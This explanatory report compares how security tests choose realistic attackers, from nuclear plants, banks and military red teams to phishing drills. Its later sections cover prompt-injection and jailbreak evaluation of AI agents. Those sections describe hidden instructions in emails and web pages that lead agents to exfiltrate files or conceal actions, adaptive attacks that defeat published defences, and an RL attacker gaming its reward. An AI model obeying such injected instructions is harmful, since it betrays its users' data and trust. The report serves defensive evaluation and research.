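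Wackenhut's recent history also gave grounds for the worry. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that some of its guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a test in 2003. Their good results in that test were therefore unreliable.

The NRC (2004) answered POGO's complaint by letter, and its inspector general opened an inquiry. The inquiry covered the NRC's 2003 search for alternatives to the industry's own team of attackers and its handling of the Energy Department's offer to provide attackers.

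The NRC kept the industry's force but put limits on it. NRC standards now cover the attackers' fitness, tactics, planning and shooting. The NRC also requires the attackers to be clearly separate from the plant's guards, and it controls the design of the exercises. A 2005 law required tests at least every three years and required the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest. Control over the design is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because it takes some of the important choices away from the attackers' employer. Separate chains of command for attackers and guards help less if the same company is paid to provide both.

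### Tests built around one bank's enemies

In an ordinary penetration test, a company might ask testers to examine one system, such as its website, for a week or two and report every weakness they find. An intelligence-led test is instead planned around a likely attacker. The Bank of England introduced such a scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for authorities across the EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that regulators select to run such tests, normally every three years.

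A test under DORA has five main steps:

1. A small control team inside the bank chooses the critical functions to test, such as making payments, and the authority approves the choice. The bank's defenders don't know that a test is coming.
2. An outside intelligence company studies who would attack this particular bank and how. It also looks for material that an attacker could use, such as leaked passwords. It then proposes scenarios, and the control team selects at least three.
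3. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan and attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. In one scenario, a criminal gang might get in through a supplier, take over an administrator's account and reach the payment system. The testers show that they could move money without moving it.
4. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they can test the later stages.
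5. Afterwards, testers and defenders compare records and replay parts of the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs.

| | Ordinary penetration test | Intelligence-led test under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A list of systems | A report on the bank's likely attackers |
| Target | Often one application or network, sometimes a copy | Critical functions on live systems, including staff and suppliers |
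| Length of attack | Days or weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| Do the defenders know? | Often | No |
| Main result | A list of weaknesses | How far the attackers got, and what the defenders noticed |

The ordinary test is cheaper and may find more weaknesses in the system it covers, but it can't show whether anyone would notice an intruder moving slowly from one system to another.

Leg-ups make up for the testers' lack of time. A real gang might spend a year trying to get an administrator's password, while the testers have about three months. But if the testers reach the payment system with a login the control team gave them, they have shown what a thief with a login could do, not how hard it is to get one.

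The scenarios also depend on what investigators know about real attackers. Sinha and colleagues say computer security has shared frameworks for describing attackers and communities that exchange intelligence about them, but neither yet covers AI systems well. The best-known framework is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. MITRE also tests commercial security products by imitating the methods of named groups. According to MITRE (2025), one scenario in its latest round imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group, and the round was the first to include reconnaissance, the stage in which attackers study their target. Even a complete imitation covers only what a group has done before, so a product that detects Mustang Panda's old malware may miss the next version.

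Banks have some reason to want a weak attacker, since they pay for the test and may have to pay for repairs. The testers want the banks to hire them again. DORA limits the effect of these incentives by involving the authority throughout. It also requires the largest banks to use outside testers, and any other firm that uses its own staff to bring in outside testers for at least every third test. The tests have no pass mark, so a bank gains less from an easy opponent than a nuclear plant does. But without a pass mark, outside observers can't easily tell whether banks are improving. The Bank of England's published summaries list recurring weaknesses, such as poor control of passwords and access rights, but don't give the attackers' success rate.

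### Can the Pentagon's red teams match a state?

A good threat report is of limited use if the testers can't carry out the attacks it describes. *Cyber Assessments*, the summary for 2019 from the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), warned of a "widening gap" between the military's cyber red teams and state attackers. For 2022, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* called the gap "large" and gave several causes. The teams had too little time on the networks, too few tools and deficient tactics. The exercises had unrealistic rules, and nobody planned the attack as one campaign from start to finish. Experienced operators were also leaving for better-paid private jobs, and much of the intelligence about advanced attackers was too secret for the teams to use fully.

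Commanders added to the problem by seldom allowing attacks with realistic effects, because they gave priority to their training objectives. As a result, DOT&E had little evidence on whether units could keep operating under a serious cyberattack. By 2023, DOT&E reported that many commands were making their exercises more realistic, which increased demand for red teams that were already understaffed.

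DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers more than 70 assessments, says that red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, red teams may have fallen behind, or both. In 2022 DOT&E did see better defences against low- and mid-level threats, and in at least two commands red teams made no headway even after being given access. But DOT&E also says that the teams need more resources, and its *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists areas where they need more expertise, including cloud systems, unusual network protocols, radio data links and AI. A foreign intelligence service with cloud specialists might therefore get into a network that had kept out a red team without them.

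DOT&E has tried to narrow the gap with longer campaigns. Exercises and tests used to give a red team a week or two. In six campaigns in the 2025 financial year, teams stayed on networks for much longer and used access gained in one part of the world to prepare attacks in another, as a state would. DOT&E also sponsored nine missions in which teams tried to get into secure buildings. At several sites, they found physical weaknesses that opened a way into the networks. A purely online attack would have missed these weaknesses.

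Commands were still wary in 2025 of attacks that might disrupt training, though they allowed controlled ones with little impact. Preparation can affect a score. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, which DOT&E partly credits to planned responses that a specialist team handed out before each assessment. This is good training, but the results probably overstate how many incidents a ship would report without the reminder.

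### Fake emails at a hospital

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this method on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight monthly rounds in 2023 (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025).

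The medical centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups each received a different lesson when they clicked the link in a mock email. The lesson was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about that email. The control group saw only an error page. The centre also randomly assigned employees in every group to one of four sequences of emails, so each email went to trained and untrained people in the same month.

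On average, the failure rate in the trained groups was only 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. How recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference. The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than training did.

| What the email was about | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Resetting an Outlook password | 1.8% |
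| A stolen login | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% |
| A document to review | 9.6% |
| A speeding ticket | 18.6% |
| A new dress code | 27.7% |
| A new holiday and sick-leave policy | 30.8% |

The holiday email fooled 31.0% of the control group and 29.9% to 32.0% of each trained group. A security manager who sent that email in January and the Outlook one in December could report a 94% fall in clicks even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues suggest that such changes in the emails may explain why some earlier studies, which followed staff over time without a control group, found larger benefits from training.

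One reason for the small effect is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though those who chose to finish may have been more careful to begin with. Also, only staff who clicked got a lesson. About 10% of staff failed in the first month, but 56% had failed at least once by the eighth, so many people who needed a lesson early on didn't get one.

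The study covered one organisation and measured clicks rather than stolen passwords. The control group's error page may also have made some people suspicious. Two earlier randomised studies of staff at other organisations found no benefit or even some harm, so the small effect is unlikely to be limited to this hospital.

The fake emails also didn't have to get past the filters, as real phishing does, because the security team set the email system to let them through. This makes sense for a test of people, but the failure rate isn't the organisation's actual risk, since the filters might stop a clumsy real email before it reaches anyone.

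### What a pass rate leaves out

The emails came from the library of Proofpoint, a security company that also supplied the basic lessons. A company that sells both the test and the training has an interest in scores that improve from year to year, and so does the manager who bought them. Nothing in the study suggests that Proofpoint made its emails easy to spot, and one from its library fooled 31% of recipients. But customers choose which emails to send, and few people outside the security department would know whether this year's were easier to spot.

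The overall failure rate depends on the mix of emails. If 90% of them are the Outlook email and 10% are the holiday email, about 4.7% of recipients will click. With the proportions reversed, about 27.9% will, even though the staff are equally careful. To forecast the click rate in real attacks, the hospital would need to know what mix real attackers send, which Ho and colleagues did not measure.

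A low failure rate can also be misleading if one mistake is enough for an attacker to succeed. Suppose an attacker sends the Outlook email to 100 people and each decides independently. Although 98.2% of people pass, the chance that at least one clicks is about 84%. Whether one click does serious damage depends on what else protects the network. This is why Ho and colleagues think that technical protection, such as a physical key for logging in, may be a better use of money than more training.

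An organisation can keep the difficulty fixed by sending the same phishing email every time, but people recognise it and warn each other. UC San Diego Health used a better method. It varied the emails and sent each one to both trained and untrained staff. The untrained group's failure rate shows how hard each email is, and the gap between the groups shows what the training adds. A nuclear regulator can't leave some plants unguarded for comparison, but it can send the same trained attackers to every plant, which at least shows which plants do better against that force.

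## How far do simple attacks overstate the safety of an AI system?

AI developers, like security managers choosing phishing emails, are tempted to use easy attacks because they produce good scores. Researchers have measured the effect by testing the same systems first with ready-made attacks and then with attacks that people or software had adapted to the target. Several systems that resisted nearly all the ready-made attacks failed in most scenarios against the adapted ones.

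### How a defence gets its score

Besides prompt injection, defences for AI models have to deal with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as help with a weapon.

AgentDojo, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, is a common test for prompt injection. Each scenario gives an AI agent an ordinary request, such as listing who is coming to a meeting, and hides a malicious task, such as emailing a stranger, in the data the agent has to read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden task. Testers also record utility, the share of ordinary requests the agent completes, because an agent that refused all work would resist every attack.

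AgentDojo's own attacks are static. The tester puts the malicious task into a standard template, runs it with and without a new defence, and publishes the difference. Nasr and colleagues argue that such results are misleading, partly because developers often use known attacks to build the defence. A model trained on a few hundred old injections may have learned to recognise little else.

A fixed set of attacks also overstates a new model's safety because the attacks in it were successful against other models. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed 62 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, unchanged, against all three models. The attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they came from, but in only 12% against the other two. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten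 Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the Gray Swan competition and saw a similar pattern. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A collection of attacks that beat last year's models will therefore probably make a stronger new model look safer than it is.

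### Twelve defences

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published tests of 12 defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks, use a separate program to detect attacks, or rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

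For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. One was an automated search. A language model wrote variations on an attack, another model scored how close each came to succeeding, and the program built on the best. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defence was a detector, the search also received the detector's confidence scores.

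A second program, which used reinforcement learning, received the method section of the defence's paper and made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per target. For some defences, its score depended on the model's probabilities for particular words, which a chatbot's customers normally can't see. Only one defence, RPO, also faced a white-box attack.

The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt but did not know whether a defence was in place.

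The table shows the static template and the automated search on a set of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, for two of the models tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
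| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, was 2%, but it rose to 96% under adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, two defences against jailbreaks. They also succeeded every time against StruQ and Data Sentinel.

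The GPT-5 Mini results show that a static test may reveal very little. The template attack had a 0% success rate against the model with no defence, so a developer using only that test would have concluded that the model needed no protection. They also could not have told whether any of the seven defences helped, though the success rates of adaptive attacks ranged from 47% to 81%. There is also no standard correction, since a static rate of zero could occur with any of those adaptive rates.

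PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary requests with it, compared with 74% without it. Part of the added security therefore came from the agent doing less work.

The competitors beat every challenge they faced. They succeeded with 265 attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because it compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

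A defence can fail this test and still make attacks harder. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of the competitors' attempts succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That difference matters a lot to an attacker who has only one try, but a competition with hundreds of persistent people mostly tests whether anyone can break the defence at all.

Adaptive attacks can produce false successes too. One reinforcement-learning attacker got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, without properly defeating the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

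### From 11% to 81%

CAISI had run into the same problem in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that used Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

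The red teamers developed their attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on others they had set aside, so the 81% doesn't come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks. A real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's setting, because the new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking systems.

CAISI also added more damaging goals to the test, such as running a malicious program, sending a user's files to a stranger, and emailing personalised phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed the attacker's instructions in these cases too. Attacks succeeded much more often for some goals than for others, and the goals achieved most often were not always the most serious, so a single average success rate could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

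### What an attacker gains from another try

Jain and colleagues measured how an attacker's success grows as it learns. They had three language models attack one another in 945 battles across 21 scenarios. In each battle, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies before writing its next attempt. The defender had no memory of previous rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All battles |
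|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

(The columns show the defending model. In their abstract for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher rates for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Anyone who stopped after the first round would have thought all three models almost invulnerable and could not have ranked them. After 15 rounds, Gemini was clearly the weakest, and the overall attack success rate was still rising.

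The attackers may have done better only because they had more tries, so the researchers tested this in three of the scenarios. With 15 attempts each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who could not see them won none of 36. At least in these scenarios, the advantage came from learning from earlier attempts.

The choice of attacker also affects the result. All three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks on each defender as the best one found alone, though they used three times as many battles. A developer who tests with only one attacking model, even over many attempts, will probably miss weaknesses that another would find.

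### One, ten and a hundred attempts

The number of attempts can greatly affect an attacker's success rate, even when nobody adapts the attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against that model, which dates from late 2025, of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred in a benchmark run by Gray Swan. The model could be called 95% or 37% secure, depending on which figure is used.

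If attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares that prediction with the reported figures. The last column uses an invented mixture, in which 9% of attempts succeed against half the targets and 0.3% succeed against the other half.

| Attempts | Reported | Every target at 4.7% | Half at 9%, half at 0.3% |
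|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The simple formula is roughly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred. The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Attacks on the easy targets succeed early, so most later attempts are made on targets where attacks hardly ever succeed. The invented mixture of easy and hard targets fits quite well, though many other mixtures would too.

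The attempts were probably not independent either. In its system card for Opus 4.5, a public report on the model's testing, Anthropic explains that Gray Swan drew the attacks from an existing pool and chose ones that had already worked against several models. If the model recognises a trick, other attacks that use the same trick are likely to fail too.

CAISI saw a similar gap when it repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, all five tasks would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts.

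Learning has the opposite effect. In Jain and colleagues' battles, independent attempts at the first-round rate would have produced about 4.7% after 15 rounds, less than half of the 11.4% observed. Three first-round successes are too few to prove much, but the experiment with and without history also suggests that learning helps the attacker. A developer therefore can't work out the risk from a patient attacker by applying the formula to a one-attempt score. The result could be too high if the targets vary a lot, or too low if the attacker learns quickly.

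Whether a safeguard appears to work can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on computer-use tasks against an adaptive attacker. With the model in extended thinking mode, added safeguards cut the success rate for a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 85.7% of cases without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. Those percentages fit a test with only 14 scenarios, so the apparent increase may be just one more successful attack, but there is no sign that the safeguards stopped a persistent attacker.

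Readers also have to check what a percentage measures. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that, with its improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks the model encountered worked. The successes might all have come from a few environments, or they might have been spread across many, in which case a persistent attacker would usually get through.

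### Results for models released in 2026

Newer models resist the standard attacks much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark for prompt injection, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
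|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

In September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

The gap between 20.0% and 2.0% is large, and all the models faced the same test. The 2.0% is not comparable with Opus 4.5's 33.6%, which came from a different benchmark. The newer benchmark uses 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Fifteen attempts from a ready-made collection are a harder test than one attempt, but an easier test than 15 attempts by someone who studies each failure.

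In Anthropic's browser test, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 alone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded in 129 scenarios when safeguards checked what the model read and reviewed risky actions before it took them. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports attack success rates of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. This looks like real progress, especially in the model itself. But zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind, and attackers may invent other kinds.

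Other developers have published fewer results that outsiders can compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known injection attacks, with no figures for repeated attempts, and that Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does separate static jailbreak tests from ones that last several turns. Another VentureBeat article describes an outside evaluation of the earlier GPT-5.2, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns.

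### Are adaptive attackers too strong to be realistic?

Developers can fairly object that few real attackers have the advantages these tests provide. Someone who hides instructions on a web page can't normally watch the agent reason about them, as the competitors could. A company may also suspend an account that sends hundreds of attacks. Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested the worst case, and they accept that detectors help stop unsophisticated attacks. A 90% success rate in their tests doesn't mean that 90% of real attacks will succeed.

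However, their attackers often needed much less than they were allowed. When the search program succeeded, its first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. Inside knowledge helped but was not essential. Against MELON on one open model, the program succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full details.

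Anyone can also open an account, practise against the same model in private, and send the victim only the finished attack. CAISI's red teamers did something similar when their attacks succeeded on tasks they had not practised on. But the attacker needs to know which model the victim uses. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks against a different model, only 12% of trials succeeded.

Some attackers don't need to try repeatedly because they have many targets. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned web page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 will be hijacked on the first attempt. An attacker who picked the best injection from a large collection would probably do better than that average.

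Whether the defender remembers earlier attempts can also make a test too hard or too easy. Jain and colleagues found that, across three scenarios, attackers won 57% of battles when the defender forgot each attempt and 31% when it remembered them. A defender that forgets is realistic if the attacker can keep opening new sessions or if a fresh agent reads each poisoned email, while one that remembers is more realistic for a long conversation with one user. The tester has to decide which case applies, and what access and budget the attacker has, before the score is very informative.

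Some defences withstand adaptive attackers. An agent that He and colleagues trained against a varied simulated attacker kept the success rates of six adaptive attacks below 10%. Nasr and colleagues did not test systems that make the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted data, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not change the plan. Such systems don't rely on the attacker being ignorant or impatient. But they suit only some jobs, since an agent that can't change its plan is of little use when the next step depends on what an email says.

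## How can a red team build a realistic attacker for an AI system?

A red team can design a realistic attacker for an AI system in seven steps:

1. Name the harm, and the deployed system in which it could happen.
2. Name the attacker and what the attacker wants.
3. Set the attacker's access, knowledge, skill, money, time and fear of detection.
4. Look for easier ways to cause the same harm.
5. Choose tools that can imitate this attacker.
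6. Agree on the rules and on when to stop.
7. Revise the attacker when new incidents come to light.

Suppose a company wants to test an AI assistant that reads its employees' email, searches company files and sends messages for them.

### Start with the harm

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the damage an attack could do and working backwards to how an attacker could cause it. A team that starts with a favourite technique will find the flaws that technique is good at finding, which may not be the most harmful ones. A team testing the email assistant might start with two harms, a confidential file reaching a stranger and a customer receiving a false invoice in an employee's name.

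The team then looks at what the system can do and where people use it. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary letters and digits. Large models can often read base64, but a small model may not be able to, in which case testing it with base64 would waste time. The same model can also be harmless in one job and dangerous in another, because a mistake in summarising patient records matters more than one in helping a novelist.

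Testers also need to know what counts as a breach. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Scale AI, recommends testing each product against its own safety rules instead of a general idea of harm. A tool for novelists, for example, may write scenes that a children's maths tutor should refuse. For the email assistant, one rule could be that no company file goes to an outside address unless the employee asked for it. A tester can check this in the log of sent messages.

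### Describe the attacker

Microsoft's red team describes each attack by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. In one example, a scammer emails someone whose AI assistant summarises their messages, and hides text in the email instructing the assistant to show a malicious link. The weakness is that language models have difficulty distinguishing instructions from data, and the impact depends on what the link does. The actor can also be an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident.

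Wang and colleagues suggest more detailed questions. What does the attacker want the model to do, and why? How many attackers are there, and how much computing power do they have? Can they find out which model they are facing, and can they keep querying it?

The answers rule out some attacks that are common in research. The customer of a commercial service can't count on unlimited queries. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need an optimised prompt, because a little extra training will usually remove the model's safeguards. Developers may still learn something from white-box prompt attacks on a model they keep private, but few real attackers work this way.

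Here are three invented attackers for the email assistant:

| | Bulk scammer | Fraud gang | Foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get anyone to open a malicious link | Get a customer to pay a false invoice | Copy the files of one project |
| Access | One email each to thousands of people | A few emails to the sales staff | Emails from the hijacked account of a trusted supplier |
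| Knowledge | None of the company | The brand of assistant and some employees' names | The assistant's tools and safeguards |
| Skill | Copies attacks from internet forums | Rewrites known attacks | Has specialists and automated attackers |
| Money and time | Almost none per target | A few thousand dollars and two weeks | Millions of dollars and a year |
| Fear of detection | Low | Moderate | High, since one alarm could end the operation |

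The red team turns each column into settings for a test. To play the scammer, it sends each popular injection once and gets no feedback. To play the gang, a tester opens an account with the same brand of assistant, practises on it for two weeks, and then sends a few emails to the real one. The specialists who play the intelligence service get full details of the safeguards, but an attack counts as a failure if the company's monitoring detects it.

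The Gray Swan competition also made attackers hide what they had done. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, a fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Across all scenarios, 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded.

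The competitors knew more than any of the three invented attackers would probably know. They could read the whole conversation up to the attack, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. A real sender would have to find out, for example, how the assistant identifies each email. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and do not treat them as an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

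A company could easily forget a fourth attacker, an employee who uses the assistant to find files he isn't allowed to see. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts overlook insiders.

### Look for an easier way in

Some jailbreak research has drawn criticism for ignoring simpler ways to get the same material. As Sinha and colleagues point out, someone who wants text that a chatbot refuses to provide may be able to find it with a web search. Similarly, the gang in the example might bypass the assistant and send customers a false invoice from a lookalike address. If that works as well, a perfect defence against prompt injection would hardly reduce fraud.

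An attacker can also combine the AI with ordinary software. In one Microsoft operation, testers first learned the names of a product's internal functions by prompting the model in a language with little training data. They then planted an injection that made the model write a script using those functions, and running the script sent private user data out of the system. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack because the harm depended on the surrounding software.

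Attackers can also find easier routes within the model itself. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused to help with illegal activities when they asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the same request across a picture.

### Tools with a built-in attacker

Most red teams use software to send prompts and score the replies. CSET examined 23 such resources and concluded that each has a built-in threat model. The designers have already decided what kinds of input the tool can send, whether the attack can change as it goes, and what counts as success.

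Garak, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA, comes with a ready-made set of attacks and focuses on prompt injection. It would suit a team imitating the bulk scammer, who sends standard attacks without watching the result. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a better choice for imitating the gang because it lets a team design its own test, but the team has to supply the data and write some of the code. Microsoft's PyRIT can use one AI system to attack another.

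Scoring is another weak point. More than half of the tools that CSET examined use AI to judge the answers, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgements are. None had explicit support for human scoring. For the email assistant, a simple program can check whether a file left the company, but deciding whether the assistant misled the employee about it takes judgement, so a person should check at least some of the scores.

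No tool can decide which failures matter, as CSET (2024) noted after that year's DEF CON hacker conference. Contestants there used a tool called Inspect to look for flaws in a single model. They had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to cause a bad answer, since a model may give one by chance. Human judges worked through the weekend to assess the reports.

### Rules and a stopping point

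According to Sinha and colleagues, the rules that cyber red teams agree with their hosts cover the scope, the legal position and what testers must not do. They may also set when the team can publish its findings. For the email assistant, the rules could allow testers to send injections to 20 volunteers and steal dummy files, forbid contact with real customers, and name someone who can halt the test.

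The team should decide in advance when to stop, because the stopping point affects the score. Wang and colleagues imagine a team that tries one brilliant jailbreak, succeeds, stops and reports a failure rate of 100%. If the team also tried 99 jailbreaks that didn't work, the rate would be 1% for the same model. A team could avoid this by giving each attacker a set number of attempts or hours and reporting every attempt.

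Wang and colleagues also ask testers to describe how the test still differs from the real world. Testers may be less skilled or less motivated than criminals, and the practice environment may be simpler than a real office. The model may also detect signs of an exercise and respond as if playing a role, for example if the testers make wild threats.

### What incident reports can supply

Attackers change their methods, so Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to update their attacker profiles often, using threat intelligence, new research, and records of what has happened on the organisation's own systems. For example, if the company's email filter starts catching injections that imitate calendar invitations, the bulk scammer in the company's next test should send some too.

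AI developers' reports on the misuse of generative AI can also help. Google's threat intelligence group published one in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI report on misuse of their models. Sinha and colleagues cite Google's report as evidence that real attackers use AI to assist with or automate parts of a cyberattack. This matters for the "skill" row in the table, because a gang with a good AI model may no longer need a programmer.

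Such reports cover only the misuse a developer notices, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented. The developer can't see what criminals do with a downloaded model on their own computers. A report about people who use AI against others also may not explain how people attack an AI assistant. An injection that hides its effects, as the Gray Swan competitors' did, might never be recorded as an incident, because the victim wouldn't know that anything had happened.

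Public databases also mix attacks with other kinds of entries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One of its entries, *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), describes a tool that OpenAI built to test its own models. Anyone who counted entries to estimate how common attacks are would include this announcement.

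### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mainly with prompt injections. It is much larger in scale than the earlier automated attacker for OpenAI's browser agent, which the company described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that training the model took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

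Under its threat model, GPT-Red may alter only one result that a tool returns to the defending model, or a few files that don't have special authority. For example, if the defender is searching the web, GPT-Red could replace one search result. It can't edit the user's file of standing instructions or change how the search tool works.

GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will change. It can try attacks on the defender a limited number of times. Afterwards it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and it often sees the probabilities the defender gave to its words.

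A program rewarded for successful attacks will look for ways to cheat, such as editing something a real attacker couldn't reach. OpenAI therefore checks each attack with ordinary code and language models. The attack may have to keep the normal format of a tool's output or stay below a certain length. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the user needs. In jailbreak training, the checks reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have. They also reject requests merely to translate forbidden material the attacker has supplied, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

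Attacker and defender train together, and each round works like this:

1. The training system picks a task, a defending model, a place for the attack and a goal, such as deleting files or sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. The checks give an invalid attack a reward of zero, even if it would have worked.
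4. The system inserts a valid attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

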